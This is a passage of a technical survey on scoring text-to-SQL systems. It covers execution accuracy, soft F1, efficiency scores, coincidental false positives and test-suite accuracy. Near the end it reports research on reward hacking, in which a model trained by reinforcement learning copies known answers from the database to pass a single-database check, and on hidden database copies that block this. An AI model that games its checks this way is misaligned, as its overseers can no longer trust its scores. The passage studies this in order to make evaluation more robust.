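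Martín-Abellán and Kröll use the relaxed version as their main measure because people who work with electricity meters often benefit from extra context, such as which meter a figure belongs to. But under this version, a system no longer has to identify which columns the user wants. On the People table, `SELECT * FROM People WHERE age >= 34` passes whether the user asked for names, ages or ids. In Spider 2.0, annotators mark the necessary columns, which limits the opposite problem of a gold query returning more than the question needs.

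The size of the test set can matter more than the choice of version of the metric. Martín-Abellán and Kröll report that, on a small local model, their full system scored 6.1 percentage points higher in relaxed accuracy than the best single-agent version. They evaluated on 49 questions, so this is a difference of three questions.

### Partial credit with soft F1

Execution accuracy gives the same score, 0, to a query that misses one row in a thousand and to a query that returns nonsense. In June 2024 the BIRD team released Mini-Dev, a set of 500 questions, and with it a score called soft F1 that gives partial credit. Moore and colleagues define it as

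$$\text{soft F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of rows that occur in both results, $FP$ the number that occur only in the predicted result and $FN$ the number that occur only in the gold result.

Take a system that forgets the condition on age and writes `SELECT name FROM People`. On the original table it returns Ana, Ben and Cy. Ana and Ben are right, Cy is extra and nothing is missing, so $TP = 2$, $FP = 1$ and $FN = 0$:

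$$\text{soft F1} = \frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 2 + 1 + 0} = 0.8$$

This query's execution accuracy is 0. A score of 0.8 is high for a query that ignores the only condition in the question, and that score depends on which rows are in the table. If the table had 98 more people under 34, the same query would get 0.04.

Soft F1 has more than one definition, and P4's score depends on which is used. If the score counts whole rows, P4 gets 0, because (Ana, 40) does not match (Ana). But according to the instructions for oneconvergence's *BIRD-SQL Mini-Dev*, a version of the Mini-Dev software, soft F1 allows for differences in column order and for missing values. Comparing whole rows allows for neither, so the score has to compare the cells within each row. P4's two rows contain two correct cells, Ana and Ben, and two extra ones, 40 and 51, so $TP = 2$, $FP = 2$ and $FN = 0$, and soft F1 is 4/6, or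 0.67.

In practice the partial credit can be small. Moore and colleagues tested five older models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Mini-Dev and found average scores of 38.28% for execution accuracy and 42.50% for soft F1. If every query that passes execution accuracy also scores 1 on soft F1, the failed queries averaged only about 0.07, so most were not close to the gold result. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest and GPT-4o-mini lowest on both measures.

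Sutanto and colleagues propose another soft F1 for systems in which a language model reads the rows and writes an answer in words, because such a model can often give a useful answer from slightly incomplete data. Their score compares every predicted column with every gold column. For each pair, precision is the share of predicted values that occur in the gold column, and recall is the share of gold values that occur in the predicted column. These are combined into an F1 for the pair, and the final score is the average of each column's best F1.

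Their example is a query with `LIMIT 4` where the gold query has `LIMIT 5`. If the values in each column are all different and the first four rows agree, every column has a precision of 1 and a recall of 4/5. The soft F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.89$$

Comparing columns separately has a serious weakness, though, because it ignores which values belong in the same row. Suppose the right result is (Ana, 40) and (Ben, 51), and a faulty join produces (Ana, 51) and (Ben, 40). Both columns contain the right values, so the score is 1 even though both people have the wrong age. Comparing whole rows would give a score of 0.

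Soft F1 measures how much two results overlap, not how close the predicted query is to being correct. If a question asks for a count and the gold query returns 42, a predicted query that returns 41 scores 0, even if only one character in the query is wrong. Soft F1 is more informative for questions whose answers are long lists.

### Rewarding fast queries

BIRD's databases are large enough for a badly written query to take a long time, so the benchmark originally reported a *valid efficiency score*, or VES, alongside execution accuracy. In the script that Xie and colleagues distribute, a predicted query must first return the right set of rows. The script then runs both queries 100 times and divides the gold query's time by the predicted query's time in each round. After removing extreme values it averages these ratios. If $R_i$ is the average for question $i$, the score is

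$$\text{VES} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i(D_i) = g_i(D_i)]\,\sqrt{R_i}$$

Under VES, a correct query scores 100 points if it is as fast as the gold query, 50 if it takes four times as long and 1,000 if it is 100 times faster. One very fast query can therefore make up for nine wrong ones. On BIRD's leaderboard in mid-2024, Distillery had an execution accuracy of 71.83% and a VES of 77.74. IBM's ExSL had a lower execution accuracy, 67.86%, but a higher VES, 80.40.

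The BIRD team stopped using VES for new submissions in August 2024 because the ratio of the two times has no upper limit. A few extremely fast queries can therefore hide the fact that most are slower than the gold queries (BIRD, 2024). Mini-Dev replaces VES with R-VES, which assigns rewards according to the same ratio.

### What benchmarks use in late 2026

BIRD still ranks systems by execution accuracy. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, describe its rule as set equality between the two results. In August 2026 they reported first place on its single-model development leaderboard, with 74.32% from one attempt per question. BIRD has several rankings, so "the best score on BIRD" depends on which one is meant. Luo and colleagues give the top test score as 72.55%, for GPT-5.5, while Kakkar and colleagues credit a system called Agentar-Scale-SQL with 81.67% on the test set. The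 lower figure is probably the best score for a single model, since Agentar-Scale-SQL generates many queries and selects among them.

The comparison rule now affects how researchers build systems as well as how they score them. Kakkar and colleagues train their model by reinforcement learning, with execution accuracy as the main part of the reward. A model trained on set equality gains nothing from sorting rows correctly or avoiding duplicates, but it loses the reward if it returns an extra column. Luo and colleagues add a step that removes columns the question did not ask for, such as a second and third email address. This may well help users, but it also keeps BIRD's rule from marking a query wrong for returning extra columns.

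Papers still report execution accuracy on Spider, as Luo and colleagues do, although it is not the official score. Spider 2.0 compares results too.

A command that adds, changes or deletes data may return no rows to compare, and none of these rules can fix that. Two newer benchmarks from the BIRD team, BIRD-CRITIC and LiveSQLBench, include such tasks and score them with test scripts. A script runs the system's SQL and then checks what the task requires, for example that a table now contains the right rows. Whoever writes the script decides which differences matter for that task, so the verdict depends on how thorough the script is rather than on one comparison rule for the whole benchmark.

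## False positives: how a wrong query passes on one database

P2 and P3 passed every version of execution accuracy because nobody in the People table is aged between 30 and 34. Most false positives of execution accuracy arise because the benchmark's database lacks the rows that would reveal the error. *R$^3$-SQL* (2026) calls this "coincidental correctness". The missing rows differ from case to case, and some are much easier to supply than others.

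### Conditions that no row puts to the test

P2 has the wrong comparison at a boundary:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34   -- gold query
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age > 34    -- predicted query
```

These queries return different results only if the database contains someone aged exactly 34. Adding a thousand people aged 50 would not help. P3, with `age >= 30`, is a little easier to catch, since anyone aged 30 to 33 would reveal the error.

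A prediction can also contain a condition that the question never mentioned. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, illustrate this with the question "Who has the highest score?":

```sql
SELECT fname, lname FROM student
ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1               -- gold query

SELECT fname, lname FROM student WHERE age < 19
ORDER BY score DESC LIMIT 1               -- predicted query
```

The prediction passes because every student in the table is under 19. Adding an older student with the highest score would expose the error, but adding one with an average score would not. A prediction that leaves out a necessary condition can pass for the same reason. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) give the example of a query that should return only employees who earn more than 50,000. A prediction without that condition still passes if everyone in the test data earns more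 than 50,000.

Kim and colleagues found a real case in BIRD. The question asks which county had the most closures in the 1980s among schools of a certain type. One query requires a closing date in the 1980s, and the other also requires the status "Closed". Both return Sacramento. Their answers would differ only if enough schools had a closing date in the 1980s but a different status to change which county came first.

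In another BIRD case, the prediction reads the wrong column. The question asks how many schools with an average maths score above 560 are directly charter-funded. The gold query looks up the charter funding type in one table, while the prediction uses a general funding column in another. Both return 2, but they could be counting different schools. This kind of mistake is easy to make on BIRD because, as Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) note in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, none of its databases has a normalised schema, meaning one designed to store each fact only once. Two queries that read different copies of a fact return the same result as long as the copies match.

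### Duplicates, joins and ties

Some errors go unnoticed because a value occurs only once in the data. Suppose the question is how many different names there are in People:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT name) FROM People   -- gold query
SELECT COUNT(name) FROM People            -- predicted query
```

Both queries return 3 until the table contains a second person named Ana. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), which evaluates queries that combine SQL with calls to AI models, reports a similar case. A predicted query left out a DISTINCT that the question required, but it passed the execution accuracy check because the data had no duplicates.

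A query that groups rows by name can also pass only because no name repeats among them. One BIRD question asks for the average writing score of each school that one administrator manages. The gold query lists each school with its score, while the prediction groups the rows by school name and averages the scores. Both return a single school, Buchanan High, with a score of 507. If the administrator managed two schools with the same name, the prediction would merge them into one row.

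A join can repeat a row even when the original table has no duplicates. BIRD's question about patients with Behcet disease has this form, leaving out the other conditions:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(patient.id) FROM patient
JOIN examination ON patient.id = examination.id   -- gold query

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient.id) FROM patient
JOIN examination ON patient.id = examination.id   -- predicted query
```

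Klopfenstein and colleagues report that both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, so each of the two patients has exactly one matching examination. The schema lets a patient have several, and a second matching examination for either patient would raise the gold query's answer to 3.

Questions about the highest or lowest value depend on there being no ties:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People ORDER BY age DESC LIMIT 1   -- gold query

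SELECT name FROM People
WHERE age = (SELECT MAX(age) FROM People)           -- predicted query
```

Both queries return Ben, but their results would differ if the table contained another 51-year-old. Renggli and colleagues counted 335 questions in Spider's test set, about 15%, whose gold queries sort the rows and keep the first few. In a random sample of these that they inspected, very few questions specified how to handle ties. On a small database without ties, every interpretation gets the same score.

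Ties can occur even where they seem unlikely. In BIRD's database of schools, an elementary school and a high school share the highest latitude to six decimal places.

Sometimes the gold query itself mishandles ties. One Spider question asks for all books with the lowest price, but its gold query returns only one book. A prediction with the same mistake doesn't answer the question correctly, but it passes on any database because it is equivalent to the gold query.

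### Missing values

If every cell has a value, a query that mishandles NULL can look correct:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM People     -- gold query
SELECT COUNT(age) FROM People   -- predicted query
```

The first query counts everyone, and the second skips people with no recorded age. One such person is enough to distinguish them.

Experts can also see false positives where there are none. The three SQL experts in Kim and colleagues' study called one BIRD prediction a false positive because one query counted all rows and the other counted charter numbers, which can be NULL. But both queries select only schools with the charter number 00D4, so neither counts a row without a charter number, and the queries are equivalent.

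### Empty results

Two empty results match very easily. Spider has a question about stadiums with a capacity between 5,000 and 10,000, but there are no such stadiums in its database. The first query below is the gold query, and the second is an invented prediction:

```sql
SELECT location, name FROM stadium
WHERE capacity BETWEEN 5000 AND 10000     -- gold query

SELECT name FROM stadium
WHERE capacity BETWEEN 5000 AND 6000      -- predicted query
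```

The predicted query uses the wrong range and leaves out a column. It still passes because Spider's usual script treats any two empty results as a match. It would fail if the database contained even one stadium with 7,000 seats.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) reports how often gold queries return at least one row on the benchmarks' original databases. In the development sets, 92.55% do on Spider and 99.87% on BIRD, which leaves about 77 of Spider's 1,034 questions with an empty gold result, but only 2 of BIRD's 1,534. A program that answered every question with `SELECT 1 WHERE 1 = 0`, which never returns a row, would score about 7% on Spider. Real systems gain less from empty results, since many of their predictions for those questions are presumably right, but the score doesn't distinguish these from wrong predictions that also return nothing.

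A count of 0 is almost as uninformative as an empty result. These figures probably don't include such counts, because a result of 0 still has one row.

An empty gold result often indicates an error in the benchmark. In Spider's test set, Renggli and colleagues found 25 questions with empty gold results, about 1% of the set, and judged 21 of the gold queries to be wrong. Most of the wrong queries compared a column with the wrong value or mishandled NULL. For example, the gold query for finding cinemas that are not showing any movies uses `Movie = 'null'`, which matches a film called "null", instead of `Movie IS NULL`.

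Errors in the data can also make a gold query return nothing. The gold query for a question about Alton airport does so because Spider's database stores the name with a space at the end. Other gold queries return nothing on every possible database. Zhong and colleagues found one that selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. No number is both at least 160,000 and at most 90,000, so a prediction can pass only if it also returns nothing.

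Checking the questions with empty results is therefore an easy way to find mistakes in Spider. It would find very few in BIRD, where *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues) reports an annotation error rate of 52.8%.

### Why a larger database is not enough

The obvious remedy is to add more rows. How much this helps depends on how often a row reveals the error. Suppose each row independently has a probability $p$ of distinguishing the two queries. One row misses the error with probability $1-p$, so a database of $n$ rows misses it with probability

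$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

If 2% of people are aged exactly 34, then $p = 0.02$ for P2. The error goes undetected about 36% of the time with a table of 50 people, and about 2% of the time with a table of 200. Reducing the chance of missing an error to 5% takes roughly $3/p$ rows, which is 150 rows for P2 but 30,000 for an error that only one row in 10,000 reveals.

BIRD's large databases miss more wrong queries than the very few this formula predicts, partly because most of their rows are irrelevant to any particular question. For example, the question about the administrator's schools selects just one school, so adding thousands of schools under other administrators would not reveal that the prediction merges schools with the same name.

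Rows in the same database are also not independent. If a table covers one secondary school, nearly all its students are under 19, however many rows it has. Suppose a query lists students but wrongly adds `age < 19`, and 2% of all students are 19 or over. If these older students are spread evenly across databases, the query passes on a table of 200 students about 2% of the time. If they are all in one database out of ten, where they make up 20% of the students, it passes about 90% of the time, because the other nine databases contain no older students, however large they are.

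Sometimes more rows even make an error harder to find. Consider a comparison with an average:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Dogs
WHERE age < (SELECT AVG(age) FROM Dogs)    -- gold query

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Dogs
WHERE age <= (SELECT AVG(age) FROM Dogs)   -- predicted query
```

These queries return different results only if some dog's age is exactly the average. If ages are whole numbers, this requires the sum of the ages to be divisible by the number of dogs, $n$. For values spread over a wide range, the chance of divisibility is about 1 in $n$. For measurements with many decimals, such as precise weights, the chance that a value exactly equals the average is practically zero. Zhong and colleagues generated 1,000 random databases for each schema, and none of them distinguished this gold query from a copy with a different comparison operator.

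The choice of rows therefore matters more than their number. Habibollah and Rafiei had language models write a small database to suit each question. For a question about the most recent Formula 1 race, the new database has 20 rows and takes up 20 kilobytes, compared with about 21,800 for BIRD's original. Requiring predictions to return the same results as the gold query on both the original and new databases lowered the scores of five systems on BIRD by 6 to 9 percentage points.

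Mitsopoulou and Koutrika (2025), in *Analysis of Text-to-SQL Benchmarks*, call the databases in all the datasets they examined, including Spider and BIRD, "toy databases". They are mainly criticizing the schemas, which all have fewer than 25 tables and fewer than 125 columns. Larger schemas would make the task more realistic and give systems more chances to choose the wrong column, but would not by themselves add the rows needed to expose a wrong query, such as a row for a person aged 34.

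### Is the right answer today enough?

Someone who uses P2 to find the people aged 34 or over gets the right answer, Ana and Ben, and may not care that the query would fail on another table. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft formalize this attitude by calling two queries *weakly equivalent* if they will most likely return the same results on the database in practical use, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent. They argue that, in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one whose flaw makes no difference on typical data.

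One problem with this defence is that data change. People save queries in reports and dashboards and rerun them every week, usually without checking the SQL. Cy is 20 now. If the ages are kept up to date, P3 will start to include Cy four years too early, and P2 will leave Cy out while Cy is 34. For this reason, Kim and colleagues instruct their language-model judge to look for flaws that would matter if the data changed.

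People run a single query to get its answer, but annotators already have the answers to a benchmark's questions, so the score is useful only as an estimate of how well a system will do on other questions and databases. A system that confuses `>` with `>=` will probably do so again, and some of the other databases will contain the boundary value. Renggli and colleagues warn that a high benchmark score can mislead people about how a system will perform in practice, partly because of such scoring errors.

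Weak equivalence concerns the database that someone actually uses, and a benchmark's database is a stand-in for it. If the stand-in is small or sparse, two queries can return the same result on it but different results on a company's own data. Zeng and colleagues themselves name sparse test data as a cause of false positives. Their argument is a better reason to test queries on realistic data than to trust a match on one benchmark database.

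Some developers already design their systems to handle these coincidental matches. The system in *R$^3$-SQL* writes several candidate queries for each question and groups those that return the same result. Because a wrong query can land in the right group by coincidence, the system also scores how well each query fits the question and chooses the best one in the group.

The defence is more convincing when the missing row is very unlikely to exist. It is fair to fail P2 because of a person aged 34, since almost any large table of people will contain one. It is less clear that a query should fail because one administrator might manage two schools with the same name. If two queries differ only on a row for a person aged 900, the difference has no practical importance, even though the schema allows that age.

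## Test-suite accuracy: many databases built to expose wrong queries

A single person aged 34 would expose P2, but random extra rows are a slow way to get one. The gold query itself is a better guide. Its condition `age >= 34` suggests testing people aged 33, 34 and 35. Zhong and colleagues turned this idea into a general procedure in 2020. It builds a set of databases for each gold query, called a *test suite*, without looking at any system's predictions. A predicted query is correct if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite. With $S_i$ as the suite for question $i$, test-suite accuracy is

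$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,p_i(D) = g_i(D) \text{ for every } D \in S_i\,]$$

### Neighbour queries

Nobody knows in advance which wrong queries a system will write, so the procedure generates some by making many copies of the gold query, each with one small change. These copies are called *neighbour queries*, and the changes are of four kinds.

| What changes | How | Example |
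|---|---|---|
| A number | add or subtract 1 (0.001 for decimals), or substitute a random number | `age >= 33` |
| A piece of text | substitute random text or part of the original, or attach random text to it | `name = 'An'` for `name = 'Ana'` |
| A comparison operator or a column | substitute another one | `age > 34` |
| A part of the query | leave it out | `SELECT name FROM People` |

Each neighbour has only one change because two changes can cancel out. For example, replacing `>=` with `>` and 34 with 33 turns `age >= 34` into `age > 33`, which is equivalent to the gold query for whole numbers. The program also avoids some deletions that wouldn't change the query's meaning, such as removing `ASC` when ascending order is the default, and discards neighbours that fail to run.

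Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, where they plant small bugs in a program and check whether its tests catch them. If the tests miss planted bugs, they probably miss real ones too. Zhong and colleagues expect databases that expose all the neighbours to expose most real mistakes, because exposing every neighbour requires exercising every part of the gold query. For example, a suite needs people below, at and above the age of 34 to expose all the neighbours of the People query.

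If $N_g$ is the set of neighbours of the gold query $g$, the aim is to find the smallest suite that distinguishes all of them from $g$:

$$\text{minimise } |S_g| \quad \text{such that} \quad \forall q \in N_g \;\; \exists D \in S_g: \; q(D) \neq g(D)$$

Some neighbours are equivalent to the gold query, so no database can distinguish them from it. The program distinguishes as many of the rest as it can.

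### Generating and selecting databases

Zhong and colleagues find the databases by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many random inputs to look for faults. Here the inputs are random databases that fit the schema. In their example, the People table has a state-of-birth column that is a foreign key to a table of states, so they fill the table of states first and then pick each person's state from it.

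Other columns get random values of the right type. Whole numbers range from $-2^{63}$ to $2^{63}$, so a purely random age would be 34 about once in 18 quintillion rows. The program therefore mixes in the constants from the gold query and close variants of them. For a query about people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice", the table might include the ages 33, 34 and 35 and the names "Alice" and "aAlicegg", along with random values such as the age 24,601 and the name "qwertyasdf".

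The program then generates databases one at a time, keeping each one only if it distinguishes a neighbour that no previously kept database has distinguished. Suppose the People query has just these five neighbours: `age >= 33`, `age >= 35`, `age > 34`, `age = 34`, and the query with no condition.

| Random database | Ages in it | Neighbours distinguished for the first time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
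| A | 33 and 24,601 | `age >= 33`, `age = 34`, no condition | keep |
| B | 33 and 35 | none | discard |
| C | 8 and 34 | `age > 34`, `age >= 35` | keep |

The suite consists of A and C. Because of the neighbour `age >= 33`, the program had to include a person aged 33, whom P3 (`age >= 30`) wrongly returns. Because of the neighbour `age > 34`, it also had to include a person aged 34, whom P2 leaves out. The suite catches P3 even though P3, unlike P2, is not one of the neighbours.

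This greedy method doesn't guarantee the smallest suite, because the program never removes a database that later ones have made redundant.

### How thorough the suites are

Zhong and colleagues built suites for Spider's development set, which has 1,034 questions over 20 schemas. The gold queries had an average of 94 neighbours each, about 97,000 in all. The program tried 1,000 random databases per schema, which took about a week on 16 processors.

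Spider's own databases fail to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their gold queries. The finished suites fail on 0.44%, or roughly 430, and going beyond about 600 databases per schema did not lower that number. Most of the remaining neighbours are equivalent to their gold queries. For example, one changes `HAVING COUNT(*) > 1` to `HAVING COUNT(*) != 1`, which makes no difference because every group has at least one row.

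The suites contain 695 databases. Questions with the same schema share a suite, so each prediction runs on 42 databases on average. Running all the gold queries takes 75.3 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on Spider's original databases. Most researchers can spare that much computing time, and they can split the work across several processors.

Neighbours are artificial mistakes, so Zhong and colleagues also checked real predictions from 21 systems submitted to Spider. The first author received these predictions only after building the suites. They sampled 100 predictions that exact set match rejected and the suites accepted, and all 100 were equivalent to their gold queries. Zero errors in 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3% among such predictions.

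The check also depends on what counts as equivalent. Zhong and colleagues treat `COUNT(state)` and `COUNT(*)` as interchangeable, but the two return the same count only if no state is NULL. The generator they describe puts a value in every cell, so its databases would not expose a query that mishandles NULL.

In a much larger test on WikiSQL, Zhong and colleagues found one wrong query that the suites accepted among nearly 200,000 predictions from eight systems. They still advise against using test-suite accuracy on WikiSQL. Its queries are so simple that the only equivalent rewriting they found was to count a different column, and a researcher may want to know if a system counts the wrong one.

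Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022) ran a check with less favourable results in *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*. They generated new neighbours that had not been used to build the suites. The table shows the percentage of these neighbours that each set of databases distinguished.

| Benchmark | Its own database | Suites from 2020 | Osokin and colleagues' suites |
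|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 89.1 | 96.1 | 98.8 |
| GeoQuery | 93.2 | 52.6 | 98.9 |
| IMDB | 14.9 | 79.4 | 99.6 |
| Yelp | 15.8 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| Academic | 5.5 | 92.1 | 95.2 |

On GeoQuery, a benchmark of questions about US geography, the 2020 suite was much worse than the single original database. One reason is that a third of the gold queries returned nothing useful on any database in the suite, because random rows rarely satisfy several conditions at once. The generator also overlooked constants in queries with table aliases, so it often didn't add the values those queries needed.

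Osokin and colleagues fixed these faults and built a separate suite for each gold query. Their program first looks for a database on which the gold query returns something, then tries to distinguish the neighbours from it. This takes 1.8 databases per question on Spider, so a few well-chosen databases can apparently replace dozens of shared ones.

### What the suites revealed about the other scores

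Zhong and colleagues then treated test-suite accuracy as the truth and measured how often the older scores disagreed with it on the 21 Spider systems. Their version of exact set match checks join conditions, unlike the official script. The figures are percentages of all questions at each level of difficulty, averaged over the systems, with the worst system's figure in brackets. Spider grades difficulty by the complexity of the gold query.

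| Difficulty | Exact set match wrongly accepts | Exact set match wrongly rejects | One-database execution wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 (2.0) | 2.2 (7.2) | 3.6 (6.0) |
| Medium | 0.2 (0.7) | 1.9 (8.0) | 5.9 (8.2) |
| Hard | 0.5 (4.0) | 4.4 (12.1) | 8.0 (10.3) |
| Extra hard | 1.7 (5.3) | 3.2 (8.2) | 11.0 (17.6) |
| All | 0.5 (2.0) | 2.6 (8.1) | 6.5 (9.0) |

Execution accuracy on one database had the larger error overall, and the error grew steadily with query difficulty. More complex queries have more parts that can be wrong, and a small database is less likely to test them all.

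A score can be too high and still rank systems correctly. To compare rankings, Zhong and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of systems. If two scores put $C$ pairs in the same order and $R$ pairs in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - R}{C + R}$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that the scores agree on half the pairs. These are the correlations with test-suite accuracy:

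| Difficulty | Official exact set match | Exact set match with joins repaired | One-database execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hard | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Extra hard | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The 21 systems form 210 pairs, so a correlation of 0.40 means that the official script put about 63 pairs in the wrong order. The repaired version got about 9 pairs wrong, and execution on one database got only about 2 wrong. The official script did well on easy questions, probably because few of them need a join.

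Execution accuracy ranked the systems so well because its error was about the same for all of them. It inflated their scores by 6.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On the hardest questions, the inflation varied more and the rankings agreed less. Even after the repair, exact set match scored one system with a test-suite accuracy of 61% about 8 points too low and ranked five less accurate systems above it.

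The inflation seems to vary more among newer systems. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) examined eight published Spider systems and found that 8.1% to 14.9% of the answers that pass on the original database fail on at least one database in the suite. For systems that pass around 80% of the questions, this amounts to roughly 6 to 12 percentage points of accuracy. A difference of that size between two systems could easily reverse their order.

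### Plugging in the gold query's constants

The 2020 figures can count a prediction as correct even when its constants are wrong. Zhong and colleagues used the option that tries the gold query's constants in the prediction, to make the comparison with exact set match fair. This turns P3 into the gold query, so no test suite can expose its error.

Plugging in constants can also hide a misunderstanding of the question. Zhong and colleagues discuss a question about the airline with the abbreviation "UAL", for which the gold query uses `abbreviation = 'UAL'`. A system might write `abbreviation LIKE '%UAL%'`, which finds every abbreviation that contains those letters. The program replaces `'%UAL%'` with `'UAL'`, so the condition finds the same airline as the gold query. The query is marked correct even though the system seems to have confused "is" with "contains".

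The five predictions about People fare as follows on a suite that includes databases A and C, with the script's usual removal of DISTINCT.

| | Predicted constants kept | Gold constants plugged in |
|---|---|---|
| P1: `NOT age < 34` | accepts | accepts |
| P2: `age > 34` | rejects | rejects |
| P3: `age >= 30` | rejects | accepts |
| P4: adds the age column | rejects | rejects |
| P5: adds DISTINCT | accepts | accepts |

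Current systems write their own constants, so there is now little reason to supply them. The 2020 average false-positive rate of 6.5% excludes mistakes like P3, and counting them would probably have raised it.

### Wrong queries that still pass

The neighbours are variations on the gold query, so the suite tests the parts of the gold query. A predicted query may have parts of its own that nothing tests. The one error on WikiSQL was of this kind, and in simplified form it looks like this:

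```sql
SELECT MAX(col2) FROM t WHERE col4 = 10                 -- gold query

SELECT MAX(col2) FROM t WHERE col4 = 10 AND col2 > 10   -- predicted query
```

The extra condition matters only if the largest matching value is 10 or less. None of the random databases contained such a case, and no neighbour required the program to look for one. Similarly, a query for people aged 34 or over that also required `name != 'Ben'` would pass unless the random names included Ben. Random data easily catches some other invented conditions. An extra `age < 900` would pass on any real table of people, but it fails when a random age is in the trillions.

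P5 shows the same weakness. Even if the script kept DISTINCT, only a repeated name in the data would expose P5. The procedure doesn't require a repeated name, because the gold query has no DISTINCT for a neighbour to drop.

Some differences are hard to expose even when a neighbour query targets them. Examples include the comparison with the average age of dogs and conditions on decimals that differ by a tiny amount. Distinguishing `COUNT(*) > 5000` from `COUNT(*) > 4999` requires a group of exactly 5,000 rows, which random generation is very unlikely to produce.

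Queries with many conditions are also hard to test, because few random rows meet all of them. Spider's development queries have at most two WHERE operations, but one query in ATIS, a benchmark of questions about flights, has 24. If a random row had an even chance of meeting each of 24 independent conditions, about one row in 17 million would meet them all. Zhong and colleagues estimate that their suites can reliably evaluate all the Spider queries, but only 76.3% of those in ATIS and 63.2% of those in Advising, a benchmark about university courses.

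### Data that could not exist

A suite never rejects an equivalent query, provided that its databases obey the schema and each query has one fixed result. But schemas leave out many facts about the world. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a table of basketball results with columns for both scores and for whether team A won. The team with the higher score wins, so `scoreA > scoreB` is a correct test of whether A won. The random generator does not enforce this rule, so it may produce a game in which A scored more and lost. The suite then rejects a query that would be right for every real game.

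In 2020 this rarely mattered, because systems tended to choose the column whose name most closely matched the question's wording. Zhong and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders specify how to generate valid databases, so that such rules are explicit. A program could also infer the rules from existing data, but they describe that as an open research problem.

### Optimising against the test

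Zhong and colleagues acknowledged that anyone could construct a wrong query that passes a suite, by making it differ from the gold query only in some extreme case, but they saw no system do this. They also warned that researchers would start to optimise for the new metric, and said that somebody should then check it again. A measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

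Osokin and colleagues showed how strong this effect is for a single database. They let systems propose one query after another until one returned the right result on Spider's own database. They then scored the chosen queries on their improved suites. These are the results in per cent on 451 development questions:

| System | Ordinary output: one database | Ordinary output: test suite | After searching: one database | After searching: test suite |
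|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 77.0 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 86.9 |
| BRIDGE | 66.8 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 81.9 |
| SQ-QDMR | 80.4 | 72.5 | 98.0 | 84.0 |

The search found many correct queries, but also many that were right only by coincidence. For SQ-QDMR, the gap between the two scores grew from 7.9 to 14.0 points.

Searching directly for queries that pass the suite gave higher test-suite scores. Those scores are poor evidence about the suites, since the same databases were used to choose and grade the queries. On a second set of 521 questions, T5-3B scored 86.8% on the suites but 85.5% on Spider's original databases. At least 1.3% of its chosen queries therefore passed the suite but failed on the original data, which suggests that the suites accepted some wrong queries. Adding the original database to each suite would have made these queries fail.

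The pressure is stronger when a system trains on the score, as in reinforcement learning. A model that can explore the database first can learn to copy the answer:

```sql
SELECT 'Ana' UNION SELECT 'Ben'
```

This query returns the right names from the original People table without checking anyone's age. Rai and colleagues tested rewards on queries like this, along with other deliberate tricks and ordinary mistakes. A reward based on one database accepted every copied answer. Making the database larger did not help, because the copied answer was still right on it. When the reward also required the right result on hidden copies of the database (usually two) with different data, it accepted none of the copied answers.

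The hidden copies were less effective against ordinary mistakes. The share of buggy queries that received the full reward fell from 29.5% to 16.8%, and the reward rejected none of the 2,847 correct queries. The changes in the copies did not affect most of the mistakes that went undetected.

Training on the stricter reward did not clearly produce a better system. Rai and colleagues trained a small model three times with a reward based on one database and three times with a reward that also used the hidden copies. The models trained with the hidden copies got 8.4% of the team's own test questions right, against 11.7% for the others. On Spider, their test-suite accuracy was 29.3%, against 27.8%. Both differences are within the variation between training runs. The two rewards disagreed on only about 5–7% of the queries the models wrote during training, so the stricter reward had little effect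 on what they learned from. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a much stronger model, trained for longer, would learn to get past the hidden databases too.

### Who uses test suites

Zhong and colleagues released suites for eleven datasets, and Spider's maintainers adopted the metric within months. Readers still can't easily tell from a published Spider score whether the system's queries had to pass a suite. Yale's *Spider 1.0* website, whose newest leaderboard entries date from November 2023, has two rankings called "Execution with Values" and "Exact Set Match without Values", with no mention of test suites in either heading.

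Research papers can be just as unclear about which measure they use. Ascoli and colleagues evaluate systems with a score they call "Test Suite Execution Accuracy", but describe it as a comparison of execution results. To show how the score can accept a wrong query, they add the condition `age < 100` to a query about dogs, which doesn't change the result because the database has no dogs that old. A test suite with random ages would expose the added condition, so their example fits execution on one database better than a test suite.

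Test-suite accuracy is still used for Spider and its variants. A survey, *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025), lists it among the common scores. *CodeS* (2024) reports it alongside execution accuracy for Spider, but not for two variants, Spider-DK and Dr.Spider, because their databases have no test suites. A suite is built for particular schemas and gold queries, so a benchmark that changes either needs a new one.

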